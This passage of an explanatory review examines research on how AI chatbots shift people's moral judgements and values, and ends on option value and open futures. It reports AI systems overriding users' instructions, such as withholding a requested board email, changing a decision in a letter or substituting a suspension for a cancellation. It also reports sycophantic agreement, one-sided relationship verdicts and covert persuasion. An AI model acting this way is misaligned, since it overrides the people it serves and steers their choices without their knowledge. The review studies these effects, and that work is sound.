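Each participant's starting rating determined which way the chatbot argued, so chance variation in that rating could look like persuasion. Suppose a woman's usual rating of some act is 5, but on any given day she is equally likely to answer 3 or 7. If she answers 3, the chatbot argues for a stricter view, and if she answers 7, it argues for a more lenient one. Two weeks later her answer will average 5 even if the chatbot has no effect, so she will seem to have moved two points in its direction, on average. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which an unusually high or low measurement tends to be followed by one closer to the average because the first was partly due to chance.

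The size of the effect depends on how stable people's ratings are. If ratings on two occasions have the same average $m$ and the same spread, and correlate at $r$, then someone who first answers $x_1$ should on average answer

$$E(x_2) = m + r\,(x_1 - m)$$

the second time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a correlation of 0.66 over about a week for moral dilemmas. With that figure, and the control scenarios' average of 5.58 for $m$, ratings that start at 7.48 should fall to about 6.83 with no persuasion at all. The observed figure was 6.81. For the stricter direction, the control average among the 26 people concerned was 5.40, so ratings that start at 3.19 should rise to about 3.94. They rose to 4.67, roughly twice as far.

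This check is rough because the correlation comes from different people judging different cases. If the Hong Kong ratings were steadier, with a correlation of 0.8, regression would explain only about 0.38 of the 0.67-point fall. Still, the check shows that regression could account for most or all of the more lenient judgements at two weeks. The stricter judgements are harder to explain this way, but they come from only 26 people.

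Comparing the two conditions on Teng and colleagues' main summary measure does not rule out regression to the mean, because the score is calculated differently in each. In the persuasion condition, any move towards the middle of the scale counts as a success for the chatbot. In the control condition, the score is the plain change in rating, so falls in high ratings and rises in low ratings cancel out. Regression to the mean therefore inflates the persuasion score but largely disappears from the control score.

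The supplement addresses regression to the mean more directly. It splits the control scenarios by whether the participant first rated them above or below 5, which gives each persuaded group a proper comparison. From the first rating to the second, only the persuaded groups changed. This is good evidence of an immediate effect, although people asked again after five minutes probably remember their first answer, so little regression would be expected.

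For the following two weeks, the supplement compares only the second rating with the third. Ratings of control scenarios that had started high fell significantly, as regression to the mean predicts, while ratings of the persuaded scenarios stayed where they were. Teng and colleagues read this as proof that the persuasion lasted, but it means that the gap between the two narrowed. Some of the effect may well have lasted the two weeks. To show how much, they would need to compare the total change from first rating to last in the persuaded scenarios with the total change in the matching controls, and they don't report that comparison.

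Randomly assigning the chatbot's direction would have avoided this problem, since regression would then affect both groups equally. Even then, the experiment could only test persistence, because participants judged the same eight acts at the start and the end. It can't show whether someone who came to excuse the manager would also excuse a head teacher who hires a friend.

### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

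In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, 200 American participants read three different real dilemmas, one after another, and wrote advice to the person facing each. One was the job offer in another city. In another, a young man with a sports scholarship wanted to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old had signed a lease two hours away from his family, who relied on him for half the rent and most of the care of a younger sibling.

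For the second dilemma only, 150 participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing. Each model had instructions to help the reader think and never to recommend an action or argue for a value. The other 50 read a fixed text of about 350 words that the same three models had written by restating the considerations already in the dilemma. After each piece of advice, everyone answered a questionnaire about their values.

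The main score measured personal focus, meaning how much people valued self-enhancement and openness to change relative to self-transcendence and conservation (security, tradition and conformity). Compared with the group that only read, personal focus rose by 0.43 points after talking with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, on a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 6. These shifts were between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. Nearly all of the change came from self-enhancement, as people gave more weight to success and status than before. Their ratings of concern for others barely fell, before adjusting for how high their ratings were overall.

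In the questionnaire after the third dilemma, the differences from the control group ranged from −0.06 to 0.08. The gap closed quickly, since people spent about six minutes on that dilemma, including the advice and questionnaire. About a third of the change came from the control group, whose personal focus kept rising, and the rest came from the chatbot users moving back.

The sample was also too small to rule out that a modest part of the shift remained. With 50 people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.37 points, roughly the size of the original shift. Three separate estimates near zero make a large remainder unlikely, but a quarter of the shift could have persisted without being detected. The conversations may also have had a later effect. By the end, chatbot users varied less than the control group in how strongly they favoured some values over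 others, though not in which values they favoured. Part of this difference arose because the control group had become more varied.

It is unclear why three different models all pushed people towards personal focus. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier audits in which commercial models expressed the individualist values of Western, educated and wealthy populations. But participants who talked with a model also spent nearly four minutes longer on the dilemma, and the design can't separate the model's effect from that of the extra time to think. How favourably participants rated the model did not predict how far their values moved.

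People reused words and ideas from their conversations in their advice, which overlapped more with their own conversation than with another person's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. Nobody scored which option the advice favoured, so it isn't known whether the shift in priorities led anyone to recommend taking the job.

### Why one effect seemed to last and the other did not

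The difference in delay can't explain the conflict. If anything, an effect should be weaker after two weeks than after six minutes, and the results were the opposite.

A more likely explanation is that one chatbot was trying to persuade people and the others weren't. The Hong Kong chatbot gave participants arguments they could remember, such as the pressure the manager was under. A thinking partner that raises points on both sides may only make some considerations more prominent for a while, much as a coherence shift does in the laboratory. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Arieli, Grant and Sagiv that supports this explanation. In that study, a 30-minute exercise designed to make people value helping others more, with no AI involved, had a detectable effect on their reported values four weeks later.

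That study also counts against another explanation, that changes last in people's verdicts but not in their priorities. When someone sets out to change people's reported priorities, the changes can apparently last for weeks.

The line between persuasion and neutral help is not sharp, though. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people discuss American defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three used the same accurate facts, but one framed them to favour lower spending and another to favour higher spending. Compared with people who used the neutral chatbot, those who used a framed one shifted their preferences in the direction of the frame, but more than half of the liberals who talked with the chatbot favouring higher spending kept their original position or hardened it. The researchers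 asked for preferences only right after the chat, so it is unclear whether a shift caused by framing alone would last like the effects of persuasion or fade like the shift in priorities.

The way participants were retested may matter as much as the chatbot. Those in Hong Kong met the same manager again, so they could have reproduced their verdict just by remembering what they had concluded about him. Rahman and colleagues always asked about values just after a new dilemma, which may have activated priorities of its own. If so, the new dilemma displaced the effect of the earlier conversation, rather than the effect fading with time. Displacement would protect someone facing a single hard decision over several weeks much less than fading would.

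The control groups also differed. Teng and colleagues compared discussing a scenario with not discussing it, while Rahman and colleagues compared talking about a dilemma with reading about it. The second comparison therefore excludes any lasting effect of simply seeing the considerations laid out.

One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign people to a persuasive or a neutral chatbot, randomize which side the persuasive one argues for, and two weeks later ask for both verdicts and priorities, half of them on old cases and half on new ones. Until then, the best reading is that the two results are compatible. The Hong Kong effect may be smaller than it looks, and what remains of it is a remembered verdict on a case that someone argued about.

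### Writing with a biased assistant

AI can also influence people's opinions while they write. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and more likely to say they held that view. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found that ChatGPT's advice on moral dilemmas moved people's judgements towards whatever position the advice took.

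The newest work, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, confirms the first finding with later technology. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Suggestions that appeared as people typed influenced them more than the same content shown as fixed text, which agrees with Rahman and colleagues' finding that conversation has an effect beyond that of reading.

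According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the shift in attitudes was nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and it appeared even among people who accepted none of the suggested words. Self-persuasion therefore can't fully explain the shift, though the Swedish choice-blindness experiments suggested that people might persuade themselves by defending an argument as their own. The survey came straight after the task, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted.

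Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not protect them. Warnings seem to work better when they say that the AI favours a group the reader opposes. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans discuss economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of a misconception. ChatGPT persuaded people less if they had first read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Someone deciding whether to move for work would not get this cue from a warning that a chatbot favours ambition, because ambition does not belong to a rival group.

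### How long AI persuasion lasts

Studies of political persuasion have much longer follow-ups and much larger samples than the experiments on dilemmas. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere had people in Britain discuss policy with chatbots told to argue for a particular position. A month later, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on people's views remained.

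In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems changed people's opinions more than canvassers or champion debaters did, in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. When 2,782 of the participants answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9. About 14% of the effect remained, with a margin of error from roughly 3% to 26%.

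These figures suggest the same pattern as the snack experiments, in which most of the change fades and a small part stays. At a steady rate of decay, the 36 to 42% of the change left after one month would fall to about 1% or less after five, which doesn't fit the figures. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different AI models.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion depended heavily on how many factual claims a persuader made, and AI systems could make about three times as many when the researchers did not restrict them to human speed and length. But inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell them apart. So a lasting change of mind may rest on a false claim, and a person who wanted to reconsider would not know which claim to check.

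Teng and colleagues suggest that influence from AI may last longer than influence from other people, because earlier work found that conformity to others' opinions fades within about three days. Hackenburg and colleagues' data allow a direct comparison. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as human persuaders did, but its remaining effect was only 1.5 points larger than theirs, and most of that difference may reflect its larger initial effect.

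| Study | What people discussed | What researchers asked later | Delay | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | A stranger's dilemma, with neutral help | Value priorities after a new dilemma | About 6 minutes | Little or none |
| Teng and colleagues | A stranger's wrongdoing | The same judgement | 14 to 16 days | Unclear |
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | The same opinions | 3 weeks | 60% |
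| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | British policy | The same opinions | 1 month | 36 to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British policy | The same opinions | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The three-week figure comes from a side test in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to take a positive or a balanced line. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. The direction didn't depend on people's starting opinions, so regression to the mean can't explain this result. It makes it more believable that some of the effect in Hong Kong lasted two weeks, though the effect here is far smaller than the one Teng and colleagues report.

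In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues studied persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for several weeks. For eight weeks after that, the chatbot quietly argued against some participants' views of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. As in the Hong Kong experiment, each person's prior opinion determined which way the chatbot argued, but the researchers scored the control group's changes in the same way, so regression to the mean affected both groups alike.

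The hidden arguments shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the shift from one openly persuasive conversation at the end (0.36). Four in ten people never encountered the subject. People whose earlier chats offered more openings for the arguments received about twice as many as people whose chats offered few, but their opinions shifted no further.

The effect of some of the arguments may have faded. Among people who gave the chatbot an opening to raise the subject within a day of the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, compared with 0.059 among those who did so within a week. Velez and colleagues caution against treating these estimates as causal, because people's own behaviour determined which group they were in, but the pattern is what one would expect if the effect of a passing remark fades within days. Eight weeks of such remarks did not produce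 a lasting change. Somebody who asks a chatbot every evening about the same conflict between her partner and her career gives it many more openings to comment than these participants gave it to mention basic income, and no experiment here covers that kind of use.

### A small choice of one's own

Neither of the two studies of moral dilemmas randomised how people resolved a conflict of their own. In Hong Kong, participants judged strangers, and the direction in which the chatbot pushed them depended on their first ratings. The American study randomly assigned people to talk with a model or only read, but it steered nobody towards staying or going, and the dilemmas belonged to other people. Rahman and colleagues note that giving advice draws attention to abstract considerations. They also suggest that people might talk longer and disclose more about a dilemma of their own, which could have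 a larger or more lasting effect. The effect could also be smaller or briefer, because people know much more about their own lives than about a stranger's and so have more reasons to draw on when resisting.

Another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to a real first resolution. Participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to keep and how much to give to Save the Children, which is a value conflict, though a very small one. Before deciding, they were randomly assigned to talk with an AI system or a professional canvasser that tried to influence their choice, or, in a control group, with a chatbot about an unrelated topic.

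People who had talked with the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked with a canvasser. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave them a new £1 and the same choice. By then the gap was 1.4 pence (margin of error −2.2 to 5.0), so at most about a third of the original difference remained, and quite possibly none. Neither group now gave detectably more than the control group. If giving once had made people see themselves as donors, as self-perception theory predicts, the group that first gave more should have gone on giving more.

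Unlike the studies of moral dilemmas, this experiment combines a randomised push, a real decision and a new decision months later. It found no sign of path dependence. But £1 is a trivial stake, the charity was the same both times, and few people would base their view of themselves on a few pence, so we can infer little from the result about a person who left a city.

When the stakes are larger, researchers could use the same light push as in the proposed experiment with volunteers and randomize which consideration a thinking partner raises first. They would recruit people still undecided about a conflict between their own values, then ask them months later how they had settled a different one. This study would also need thousands of people.

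It would also have to drop the scripted opening question that made the American experiment so well controlled. Everyone in that experiment asked the same question first, partly so that the model couldn't just agree with whichever way they were leaning. People who bring their own dilemma to a chatbot often reveal their leaning in the first message, and the chatbot's sycophancy could then strengthen a resolution they had half made before they asked.

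## Records of how people use AI for personal decisions

Companies can see in their own logs how often people bring a personal decision to a chatbot, and roughly how often the chatbot simply agrees with them. The best count is in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and removed repeat users, which left about 639,000. An AI classifier identified 37,657 of these, or about 6%, in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives, such as whether to take a job or move across the country.

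Health made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and money 11%. Not all of them involved a value conflict. Someone asking about the right dose of a medicine usually isn't torn between two things she cares about. But someone who asks Claude to polish a resignation letter may be settling a serious conflict, and the classifier would probably miss her because she hasn't asked what to do. Careers and relationships, the two subjects in the job case, account for about 2.2% of all the conversations. That is a rough guide to how often people use AI when they settle value conflicts, since nobody has counted such cases directly.

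Anthropic also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check each guidance conversation for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. If the woman with the job offer calls her partner selfish for wanting to stay and Claude agrees, that removes much of the case for staying before she has weighed it.

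Anthropic attributes the higher rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations to people pushing back more (in 21% of them, against 15% on average elsewhere) and Claude giving way under pressure. Sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But six more conversations in a hundred with pushback, each nine percentage points more likely to be sycophantic, would add only about half a point to the rate, and the gap between relationships and the overall rate is 16 points. The link with pushback also partly comes from how sycophancy is measured, because Claude can only fail to hold its position if somebody challenges it. One-sided accounts are probably a bigger cause, since people usually give them in their first message.

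To reduce the problem, the company wrote artificial relationship conversations with the kinds of pushback that had led to sycophancy. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for Claude's behaviour. Researchers then tested the resulting models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Another new model, Claude Mythos Preview, also improved, and both did better on other subjects. Anthropic doesn't credit the new training data with the whole improvement, because much else changes between models. The test also used unusually hard cases, so it doesn't show how far the 25% rate fell in ordinary use.

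About 22% of people mentioned they had also turned to family, friends, professionals or other sources. The transcripts don't show what anyone did next, or who they would have asked if Claude hadn't been available. Claude's users aren't typical of the population.

### Young people asking for advice

Surveys give a better idea of how many people consult AI during adolescence, when many of their values are still unsettled. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. Among the 86% who used AI, 49% had asked it for advice on decisions about their future or goals, and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Those groups were about 42% and 32% of all the children surveyed.

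Other surveys have produced lower figures. In autumn 2025, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), based on a survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 that November, reports that nearly a fifth had used them for mental health advice, many apparently without any adult knowing. Use may have grown by the following March, but the questions also differed. Common Sense Media asked about AI of every kind, not only chatbots, and a child can ask AI about a quarrel with a friend without thinking of it as emotional support. Common Sense Media's question about the future is the most relevant here, because choosing a college or a career is often a person's first hard trade-off.

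Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,850 chatbot users aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France for *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*. Among those who had used chatbots for personal advice, more than 30% in the United States and Brazil often asked about college or career planning. At least half in every country had also asked a parent or friend about the same subject, so for many of them AI is one adviser among several.

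Heavy users seem to depend on chatbots more. Of the American teenagers who used a chatbot daily, 49% agreed that they feel the need to consult one before making decisions, compared with 18% of less frequent users. Teenagers who find decisions hard may use chatbots more, which would be another case of Heckman's spurious dependence, so the difference doesn't show that daily use creates the need.

### Asking for a moral verdict

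People sometimes ask an AI system to judge for them rather than help them think. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They use the term "value judgment distortion potential" for cases where users delegate moral judgements, or their understanding of their own values, to an AI system, so that its values could override theirs.

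Anthropic's summary of the research gives the example of a person deciding whether to quit a job. The person starts to give job titles and salary more weight than creative fulfilment, although fulfilment is what they actually value. The researchers rated whether conversations had the potential to cause this effect, not whether they did.

They rated each conversation from none to severe. A conversation counted as moderate if, for instance, someone regularly asked Claude to decide what was right or wrong, and as severe if they systematically handed over their moral judgement. About one conversation in 210 was moderate and one in 2,100 was severe. Together, these two groups made up 7,883 conversations, or one in 190. At the same severe rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe ones daily.

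About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

In the severe relationship cases, users actively sought verdicts, repeatedly asking questions such as "am I wrong" and "does he love me". Claude called their partners manipulative or narcissistic and told the users to leave or block them, without first asking what the users wanted from a relationship. Users seldom objected, and some appeared to end relationships because of these verdicts. Objections were rare partly because of how the researchers chose the cases, since users who argued with every verdict would be less likely to count as having let Claude judge for them.

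In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average when the transcript suggested that a person had made a judgement or taken an action against their own values. These lower ratings are less informative than they look, because the researchers used regret as one sign of such cases, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a good rating.

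If companies trained their models to maximise approval, these ratings would lead the models to give more verdicts. Sharma and colleagues tested something close to this with 360 invented prompts designed to invite verdicts. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and picked the best using a preference model, which is trained to predict which replies people favour. This did not change the share of disempowering replies much. So this preference model did not reward verdicts as strongly as the thumbs-up data might suggest, but it did not discourage them either.

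The clearest signs of harm came from a group of about 50 cases in which users sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many soon regretted it, and told Claude "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Some of the messages had damaged the relationship or led the other person to block them.

These people quickly returned to their own view, sometimes at once, so the resolution did not last in their minds, but by then the message had already arrived. A ready-made message lets people act while a coherence shift is strongest, and that may have happened here. However, people also regret messages they wrote themselves, and the study does not compare how often people regret each kind.

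### What one conversation can't show

Suppose two women ask Claude whether they were wrong to turn down a job for a partner's sake, and Claude tells both that they made the right choice. Their transcripts could be identical even though one has put people before work for years, while the other was undecided and will refuse her next offer because of Claude's answer.

The researchers examined each conversation in isolation, so they didn't know what a person valued beforehand or how that person resolved their next conflict. In the 1.5 million conversations, they detected no case in which someone had actually made a value judgement that wasn't their own. But they could have detected one only if the user had recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Someone who realised it a year later would have little reason to return to the conversation to say so.

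Sharma and colleagues suspect that small distortions compound. A person who acts on values that aren't really hers may end up in circumstances that reflect those values, and drift further from what she cares about. This claim about path dependence is plausible, but researchers would have to follow the same people from one decision to the next to test it.

Linking each user's conversations would help but would not separate true from spurious dependence. Anthropic suggests interviewing people some time after they receive guidance, which would let researchers follow up after a delay and learn something about what people did. Researchers would still need to vary Claude's replies at random to learn their effects. Even then, persistence can be hard to establish, as the two-week retest in Hong Kong showed.

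### When the assistant remembers the old decision

The regretted messages show that circumstances can preserve a decision after the person has changed her mind. An AI assistant that keeps a record of earlier conversations can do the same. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied assistants that let old information about the user override a new instruction without the user's permission.

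Yang uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant gives too much weight to what a user seemed to want before. This is different from the user's own values being locked in. The user may have changed her mind without difficulty, but the assistant makes it harder for her to act on the change. The problem also differs from sycophancy, in which an assistant gives too much weight to what the user wants now.

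Yang began with public reports and kept 118 from Reddit, Xiaohongshu and other sites. In one, a user asked for a last image prompt after several earlier "final" attempts. The assistant listed what the user had tried that day, called it procrastination and refused. In another, a programmer who wanted to learn had told the assistant at the start of a project never to write complete code. When he later asked for complete code, it refused, and he was delighted. The programmer had asked the assistant to enforce a personal rule of the kind Nozick describes, but the first user hadn't asked it to comment on procrastination. People post the stories that strike them, so these reports can't show how common either experience is.

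To test models directly, Yang had six of them spend ten rounds advising a simulated executive who had removed a senior engineer. In some runs the executive defended the decision or wavered over it, then asked for an email offering the engineer the job back. In others the executive came to regret the decision, then asked for an announcement ruling out the engineer's return. The models supplied the document in 197 of 270 runs. Without the earlier conversation, the five models Yang tested this way supplied it in all 130 runs. The earlier conversation therefore caused the resistance. However, the executive never gave a reason for the change, and a good human assistant might also have asked for one.

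In another scenario, a founder discussed taking the company public, decided during the conversation to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Many of the emails described a pause or delay instead.

| Model | Alex document supplied (of 45) | Board email as asked (of 15) | Board email with the decision changed | Board email withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
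| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board email) | 45 | 0 | 13 | 2 |

A model that looks compliant in one task may not be in another. GPT-5.5 supplied every document about Alex, but the closely related GPT-5.4 never wrote the board email as asked. Even in the Alex task, 71 of the 197 documents contained unrequested changes, mostly added apologies or softer wording. Yang did not run the board scenario without a history, so the models may have been responding partly to the plan itself, not only to the history.

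Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld nearly everything here, but Anthropic describes the same model reversing its answer when a user pushed back on whether her texts were clingy. One model can therefore yield too easily and also keep to a position too long. Part of the reason may be that Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation, as Anthropic notes. This could lead it to repeat an early flattering answer or to defend a plan that the user has dropped.

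### The suspension letter

Yang then tested how this affects people. In an online experiment, 360 Americans imagined managing a $10,000 investment in a start-up. They picked their three strongest reasons for supporting it and worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending it to other investors. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor pulled out $6,000. All participants chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling the investment.

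The assistant's response was assigned at random. For some participants, it wrote the cancellation letter. For others, it first questioned the decision, opposed it openly or asked whether they wanted to hear its view. The remaining participants received a letter that only suspended the investment and did not point out the change. At the end, all participants said whether they now wanted to cancel or suspend the investment.

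| What the assistant did | People | Sent cancellation | Sent suspension | Sent nothing | Wanted suspension at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 60 | 88% | 0% | 12% | 43% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the person's own earlier reason | 62 | 47% | 0% | 53% | 65% |
| Questioned it without citing a reason | 60 | 55% | 0% | 45% | 57% |
| Asked whether to give its view first | 61 | 61% | 0% | 39% | 57% |
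| Openly opposed the decision | 57 | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Wrote a suspension letter instead | 60 | 12% | 75% | 13% | 70% |

In the last group, 45 of 60 people sent a letter that contradicted the instruction they had just given. Afterwards, 34 of the 45 said they wanted a suspension, and the other 11 said they had meant to cancel.

Those 11 people are the most striking result but not the strongest evidence, because letters often failed to match stated intentions even when the assistant followed instructions. In that group of 60, 53 people sent the cancellation letter and seven sent nothing, yet 26 said at the end that they wanted suspension. At least 19 people therefore sent a cancellation but said they preferred to suspend, perhaps because they were wavering over an imaginary investment. The stronger evidence is the 45 letters that contradicted an instruction and the rise from 43% to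 70% in the share of people who ended up wanting suspension.

That rise resembles the Swedish choice-blindness experiments, in which people accepted an altered answer as their own and later moved towards it. Participants who received the altered letter were no more likely to feel that the assistant was trying to change their mind than those who received the letter they had asked for. Participants noticed such attempts much more when the assistant argued openly. Open argument stopped many people from sending a letter, but those who did send one all sent the letter they had asked for.

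Participants could not edit the letter, and a request to change only its tone produced another suspension letter, which may have inflated the number sent. The replies were scripted, and the shared history came from a single session, not months of stored memory. Yang excluded 125 people who took part during a technical problem, though including them gave similar results. The final question came immediately after the letter, so the experiment can't show whether people who came to favor suspension still did the next day.

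### Whom people turn to next

Using AI for one decision may also affect whom a person consults about the next. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that people often receive emotional support from AI by accident, while asking for help with something like a tense email, and then come back for more. They call this path dependence, meaning the influence of previous choices on future ones. They argue that early choices make the chosen path seem easier and make it harder to switch to another.

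Their most direct evidence is a study of 981 people who talked with ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers assigned each person personal, open-ended or non-personal topics, and asked at the start and end whether they would prefer to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. With open-ended topics, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. With non-personal topics, the changes were negligible.

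Because the researchers assigned the topics, the differences are unlikely to come only from people who already liked confiding in AI. But the study measured people's stated preferences, not whom they later confided in, and it compared only the beginning and end of the month. It shows that repeated conversations affected a stated preference, but not that one early choice changed a later one or that the preference would survive a month without the chats. It also doesn't cover how people weigh their values.

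It could still matter for value conflicts, because an adviser whom someone consults every day can renew an influence that would otherwise fade. Suppose each conversation shifts a person's weights by an amount $s$, and a fraction $r$ of the accumulated shift remains by the next conversation. After many conversations, the shift just after each one approaches

$$\frac{s}{1-r}$$

If half of a conversation's effect remains the next evening, the total effect of nightly conversations levels off at twice that of a single one, or at only 1.11 times if a tenth remains. In both cases the shift fades once the conversations stop, so it could persist for years without being locked in. Real influence may not accumulate like this, since people who saw more of the hidden arguments in Velez and colleagues' experiment did not change their opinions more.

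## Whether the ability to change one's mind should be protected

Keeping a person's choice open usually burdens someone. An employer may have to hold a post for her, a landlord may have to accept a break clause, or she may never quite settle into the life she chose. Whether the ability to change her mind is worth that burden depends partly on how much she could still learn, which economists have a way to quantify.

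### What an open choice is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions about developing land that nobody can later restore. Claude Henry published a related analysis the same year. A government that leaves a forest standing can still clear it next year, but it can't undo the clearing. If research might soon show that the forest is unusually valuable, being able to wait for the result is worth something. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older idea with the same name.

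Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying with her partner (B) is certain to be worth 6 to the woman with the job offer. Taking the job (A) will prove to be worth either 10 or 0, with equal chances. If she has to commit now, the job is worth 5 on average, so she does best to stay and gets 6. If she can wait until she knows, she will take the job when it is worth 10 and stay when it is worth 0, which gives her 8 on average. Keeping both options open is therefore worth up to 2, less whatever the waiting costs her. In general,

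$$V = E[\max(A,B)] - \max(E[A],\,E[B])$$

where $E$ is the average over everything that might happen. If waiting is free, $V$ can't be negative, because she can always ignore what she learns.

But $V$ can easily be zero. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the person learns something by waiting. That value also depends on how reliable the information is. If the woman's impression of the job after a month of enquiries is right with probability $q$, a good impression makes the job worth $10q$ on average, and waiting is worth $5q-3$. An impression that is right 80% of the time is worth 1, and one that is right 60% of the time or less is worth nothing, since even a good impression would not justify moving. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*,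 argues that a person should commit once waiting loses more than the information is expected to be worth, so the woman should decide now if a delay is likely to lose her the job.

Estimates of option value in practice are scarce. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Their answers implied that, to give up another year of learning, they would want compensation of more than 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup. This suggests that people may value the chance to learn very highly. In a study of Costa Rican forests, uncertainty justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary estimates of the forest's worth right. If value conflicts are similar, a person may often gain more by thinking harder about what each option is worth to her than by keeping both open.

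### Open futures and changing selves

The philosopher Joel Feinberg made a stronger claim about children, arguing in a 1980 essay that a child has a right to an open future. A six-year-old can't yet choose a religion or a profession, but adults can already violate her right to choose one later, by making sure that she has no real choice when she grows up. Feinberg called such rights "rights-in-trust", because adults hold them for her until she can use them. One of his test cases was a 1972 US Supreme Court decision that let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. A child whose education prepares her only for farm life will find it much harder to become an engineer, even if she later wants to.

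No upbringing leaves everything open. Making a seven-year-old practise the violin for four hours a day rules out other ways of spending her childhood, but not doing so probably rules out a career as a soloist. Parents can at most avoid narrowing her choices without good reason. A child's right to an open future also protects her mainly from other people. A student in identity foreclosure, who has never considered anything but medicine, may have had every opportunity to consider other careers, in which case nobody has wronged her.

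An adult's choice may change the values they would use to judge it, a problem that Feinberg's argument does not cover. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. Before having a child, a woman can't know what it will be like for her, so she can't put numbers such as 10 and 0 on the outcomes. She also can't assume that she will still accept her present scale afterwards. Paul suggests that people can instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

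Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), thinks a person can still calculate. He proposes that she average the values of her past, present and future selves:

$$U(o) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(o)$$

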